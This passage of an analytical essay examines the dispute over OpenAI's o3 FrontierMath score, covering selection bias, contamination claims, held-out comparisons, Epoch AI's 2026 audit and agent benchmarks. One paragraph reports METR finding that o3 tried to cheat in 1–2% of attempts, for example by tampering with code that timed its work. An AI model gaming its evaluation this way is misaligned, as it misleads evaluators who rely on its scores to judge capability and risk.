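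The bias would be smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the average excess would fall to about 3.2 points. That could still reverse the ranking of two companies whose models were close. But the bias is far too small to turn 2% into 25%, since choosing the best of ten versions of a model whose true accuracy was 2% would add less than 2 points.

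Many rounds of selection, each starting from the last winner, could produce a larger bias. OpenAI had little time for this, at least with the full set of 180 problems, which dates from 26 November, 24 days before the livestream. It may have received some of the problems earlier. According to Epoch AI's figures, it had delivered only about two thirds of the problems by early December and had not finished writing the rest. This contradicts Delip Rao, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, who wrote that OpenAI had had all of the data "from the beginning".

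### Whether the score was real

If selection could not produce most of the gain, the main remaining suspicion is that OpenAI trained on the problems or on material derived from them. The company did not address this for several days. On 21 January, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access to the problems when training o3. Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly", including on new data made from them. Otherwise, he said, people should not take the company seriously.

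Nat McAleese, the OpenAI researcher who had called FrontierMath "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" in December, gave a fuller answer. In statements that bruce had added to the summary by 24 January, McAleese denied that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from or inspired by it, or on data chosen to target it. He also said OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said the company downloaded the problems long after freezing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after picking the version to announce.

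If this is accurate, OpenAI neither trained on FrontierMath nor hill-climbed on it to get the December score. The dates are plausible because Epoch AI began the project only a few months before the livestream. But McAleese was describing his employer's conduct, and outsiders could not inspect the records. The statements bruce quoted also do not explain how OpenAI chose the test settings, such as the number of attempts at each problem, which mattered a lot for o3, and they do not rule out using FrontierMath to develop later models.

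Mowshowitz's section does not mention McAleese's denial. He wrote that OpenAI had made a "pinky promise" not to train on the data and that "presumably they still hill climb on the results". He was right that the promise was weak protection, since Epoch AI had no way to check it. Samin offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse to put the promise in writing. A written promise would have been just as hard to check, but breaking it would have carried a greater legal risk. Mowshowitz was guessing about the hill-climbing, and McAleese's account contradicts that guess for o3.

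Marcus went much further, calling the December presentation "rigged". He complained that OpenAI had not published which problems o3 solved or its reasoning on them, and had not let Epoch AI test o3 on the holdout set. The first complaint was reasonable, although publishing the full reasoning would have exposed the problems. In the second, he assumed that Epoch AI already had a holdout set. None of this was evidence that OpenAI had cheated. The post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, which also criticised the company, argued that cheating was unlikely because FrontierMath was too valuable as a test for OpenAI to spoil it by having a model memorise the answers.

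Glazer took the most careful position. He believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. He knew the problems and the arrangement better than most commenters, though he also worked for an organisation that OpenAI was paying.

### Habit or plan

Critics also disagreed about why OpenAI had kept the deal quiet. Gooen wondered whether it was "maliciousness or carelessness". He found it sloppy that the contract let Epoch AI reveal the funding soon after the launch, which would make OpenAI look worse than disclosing it early. Samin saw the episode as part of a longer history of misleading conduct, including deceiving OpenAI's old board and using secret agreements to stop former employees from criticising the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that OpenAI might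 benefit from hidden complications in its research reports, because supporters can believe the impressive result while sceptics dismiss it.

Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky's theory was probably too clever. His own "strong supposition" was that OpenAI had no specific plan and was behaving as it always did. He believed that it required confidentiality from all its data suppliers, and that nobody at the company had realised that a supposedly independent test was a different kind of purchase. He also blamed Epoch AI for not negotiating hard enough. He added that, judging by its earlier safety report on o1, OpenAI did not care much about accuracy in such matters.

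He gave no evidence about OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers. His account is also not quite consistent, since he wrote that OpenAI had made the deal confidential "to hide it", which suggests that someone saw a reason to hide it. According to Epoch AI's clarification page, Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. So at least one person at OpenAI had to consider the request while the public still thought FrontierMath was an independent test. That person may have had an ordinary commercial reason to wait, since news that OpenAI had commissioned a very hard mathematics test would have given competitors a hint about o3. Even so, OpenAI left the request unmet for about six weeks, which is harder to explain by a standard clause that nobody had thought about.

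## What later tests and events showed, 2025–2026

### o3-mini and the problem of proofs

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, and its FrontierMath score was soon in dispute. OpenAI got 32%, while Epoch AI got 11%. They also disagreed about which problems the model could solve. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 research problems, only slightly below its overall rate, while Epoch AI found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on the two harder tiers.

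Elliot Glazer had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he wrote that it was extremely long, and that the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in. He added that OpenAI had published two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI did not know exactly how OpenAI got the higher scores, and he was "pretty sure" that the public could not get such results from the model.

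David Matolcsi, who wrote the post, thought the kind of problem mattered more than the computing power. In his trials, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, and it did somewhat worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had in ninth grade. One problem was to decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while also making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils, including an eighth grader, solved it in December 2024, but o3-mini got even the final answer wrong every time he tried it.

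Matolcsi blamed the need for answers that a program can check. He had helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. He wrote that the main idea of a problem in the AIME, an American contest, is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty is calculating correctly in the time allowed. If many FrontierMath problems were like that, even in Tier 3, a model could score well and still be poor at proofs. He admitted that he would not know what to conclude if the next model scored 60%.

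He acknowledged that his trials were limited because he used the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, without the very long reasoning behind OpenAI's 32%. But he was right about proofs for the models that people could use. In March 2025, researchers tested o3-mini and five other leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, and expert graders gave none of them more than 5%.

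This weakness did not last long. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO that summer by solving five of the six problems, about seven months after Glazer had expected o3 to do it easily. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. Matolcsi's point about the answer format still applied after AI systems had improved. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

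### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for it. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, the released model's score matched the lower score in OpenAI's December results. That lower score, shown by the dark part of OpenAI's bar, was about 7%, but a three-point difference between tests of this size can easily arise by chance.

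Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap with the 25% headline: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, it may have used more test-time compute, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. If the larger set contained the smaller one, and o3 had repeated its 45 or so correct answers but failed every added problem, it would still have scored about 15%.

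The model had changed too. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper, faster and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation could check this better than Epoch AI because it had tested the December version itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the foundation found the released o3 did significantly worse on its puzzles. The foundation also said that every compute setting on offer was smaller than the version it had tested.

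Epoch AI's limits may also have lowered the score. Its scaffold normally stopped a model after 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once. These figures don't directly measure o3, but they show how much one model's score can vary with the token limit and the number of runs, without any cheating.

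The gap between 10% and 25% is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that had memorised the answers should not have needed aggressive settings to produce them, and the dark part of its bar should have been higher. The headline was still misleading, because OpenAI set o3's score beside a 2% record from models tested under much tighter limits and then released a different o3. Publicly available models reached the advertised level only that summer, when ChatGPT Agent averaged 27% on a single run and GPT-5 scored 25%. Tamay Besiroglu had forecast 25% for the end of 2025, so he was wrong by a few months rather than a year if judged by released models.

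Glazer had said in January that Epoch AI could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on the holdout set. No holdout result for the December version seems to have appeared. The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer had been naive to expect one. Glazer had reasoned that people who lie usually get caught and lose more in reputation than they gain. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer replied that this makes sense in science, but that Glazer did not understand the world he now worked in. Epoch AI did complete an independent test of the released o3, so Romer was too pessimistic about outside testing in general. A holdout score for the released version would have shown little, because the holdout for Tiers 1–3 eventually had only 53 problems. A model that solves 10% of problems should get about five of those right, and chance alone could easily make that three or seven.

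Mowshowitz reviewed the released model in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* and liked it very much. He expected to use it for most of his own queries, mainly because it combined web search, Python and other tools so well. He quoted the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, who noted that o3 had scored slightly below o3-mini on FrontierMath and that the new o4-mini had almost doubled o3's score. Mowshowitz called o3's relative weakness there "a big hint" but didn't say of what. He also didn't mention the 25% score from December, which is surprising because he had written in January that OpenAI was presumably hill-climbing on the test.

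He was more worried about the model's honesty and about how little time outsiders had to test it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had three weeks and found that o3 tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. METR caught seven such cases in one set of 164 attempts. If METR had counted them, o3's total would have been well beyond expert performance.

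Two days before o3 came out, OpenAI had also revised its preparedness framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz asked whether the company would change those rules to let a model pass. He believed it had not, but added that if it had, "I wouldn't know". He had had a similar difficulty with the promise not to train on FrontierMath, because he could not tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

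### Results on held-out problems

Epoch AI has published separate scores for later OpenAI models on the problems OpenAI could see and those it could not. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, while the other 20 are held out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that were held out. If access had helped, held-out problems should have made up a low share of those solved. The figures for the next two models come from Epoch AI's post on GPT-5.2 Pro and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

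| Model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row suggests an advantage from access. GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of the 290 problems overall. If its true success rate was 50% on both groups, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)), or about 7.6 percentage points. The 10-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly one time in five. Epoch AI called neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

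But the test is too weak to rule out a small advantage for OpenAI. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +25 points. Picking the luckiest of ten versions of a model would add only 3 to 5 points, which a comparison like this one would usually fail to detect. Even if Epoch AI had held out half of the 290 problems, the standard error would be almost 6 points.

The Tier 4 results need a different explanation, because the models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received. For GPT-5.2 Pro, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The most likely reason is that the 20 held-out problems are easier for AI. All three models attempted the same 20, so their results are not three independent pieces of evidence. A difference in difficulty could also hide a modest benefit from OpenAI's access to the other problems. Running a competitor's model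 on both groups would help to separate the two effects.

The holdout is also less secure in Tiers 1–3 than in Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, but officially has no statements of the held-out problems in Tier 4. Yet Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which means sending the problems to OpenAI's servers and trusting the company not to keep them. Epoch AI has guarded against this risk with at least one other developer, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a different host "for data security".

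None of this tests Nat McAleese's account of o3, because GPT-5.2 Pro came out about a year after the December livestream and OpenAI could have behaved well with one model and badly with the other.

### The audit of 2026

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical and compared their frequency with that of errors in other major benchmarks.

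In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and allowed for 10% in its calculations. Between them, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that existing models would stay below 70% however many times it ran them. The audit later addressed errors in about 43% of Tiers 1–3, so the models' apparent limit was probably due in part to errors in the test.

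Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings broadly similar. The higher scores are what one would expect if most of the errors had caused the program to reject correct answers. Because the rankings changed little, comparisons between models from before June 2026 are more trustworthy than any single percentage from that period. The held-out comparisons are an exception because they compare scores on different problems, and a higher share of faulty problems in one group could have produced a gap by itself.

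o3's December score of 25.2% is now hard to interpret. If errors were as common in its 180 problems as in all of Tiers 1–3, and it was marked wrong on every faulty one, its 45 correct answers came from only about 103 sound problems, a success rate of about 44%. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the score may have understated what the December system could do. Epoch AI has rescored some older models on the corrected problems, but it cannot rescore the December o3 without OpenAI's help because OpenAI never released that version.

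By September 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of the test's problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. If Epoch AI kept its held-out problems through the audit, the model missed at most one of them, so memorised solutions cannot explain the score. OpenAI's table also lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had no access to the problems, so by then a competitor could do very well without it, whatever OpenAI's access was worth in January 2025.

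Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra also set a record on a broader index of mathematical ability on 16 September, based on Epoch AI's own measurements. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had announced a successor test, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. The test deals with Matolcsi's complaint because it requires proofs, and with the complaint about access because there was no answer key to give to a sponsor.

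### Agents and the AGI claim

Altman wrote only that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so strictly speaking his forecast could not fail. OpenAI released an agent that year, but agents could do very little paid work from start to finish. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave them real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The index gives no credit for half-finished projects, so it would miss an agent that made a programmer faster. But a company could not have replaced many freelancers at that rate, and Altman's forecast was premature for most remote work in 2025.

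Agents were improving quickly by September 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists among its tests of professional work, up from 18.1% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, because the tests set different tasks. Like the o3 score, they are OpenAI's measurements of its own systems, though its tables include some tests on which a competitor did better.

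People disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, partly because they defined it differently. When o3 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, and did not mind if others declined to call that AGI. Mowshowitz thought Cowen's examples mainly rewarded gathering detail, which o3 did best. He wrote that o3 was "definitely not AGI, not by 2025 definitions", and that this was good because nobody was ready for AGI. OpenAI's definition requires a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench does not show that it meets that standard, so Altman's claim to know how to build AGI was still unproven in September 2026.
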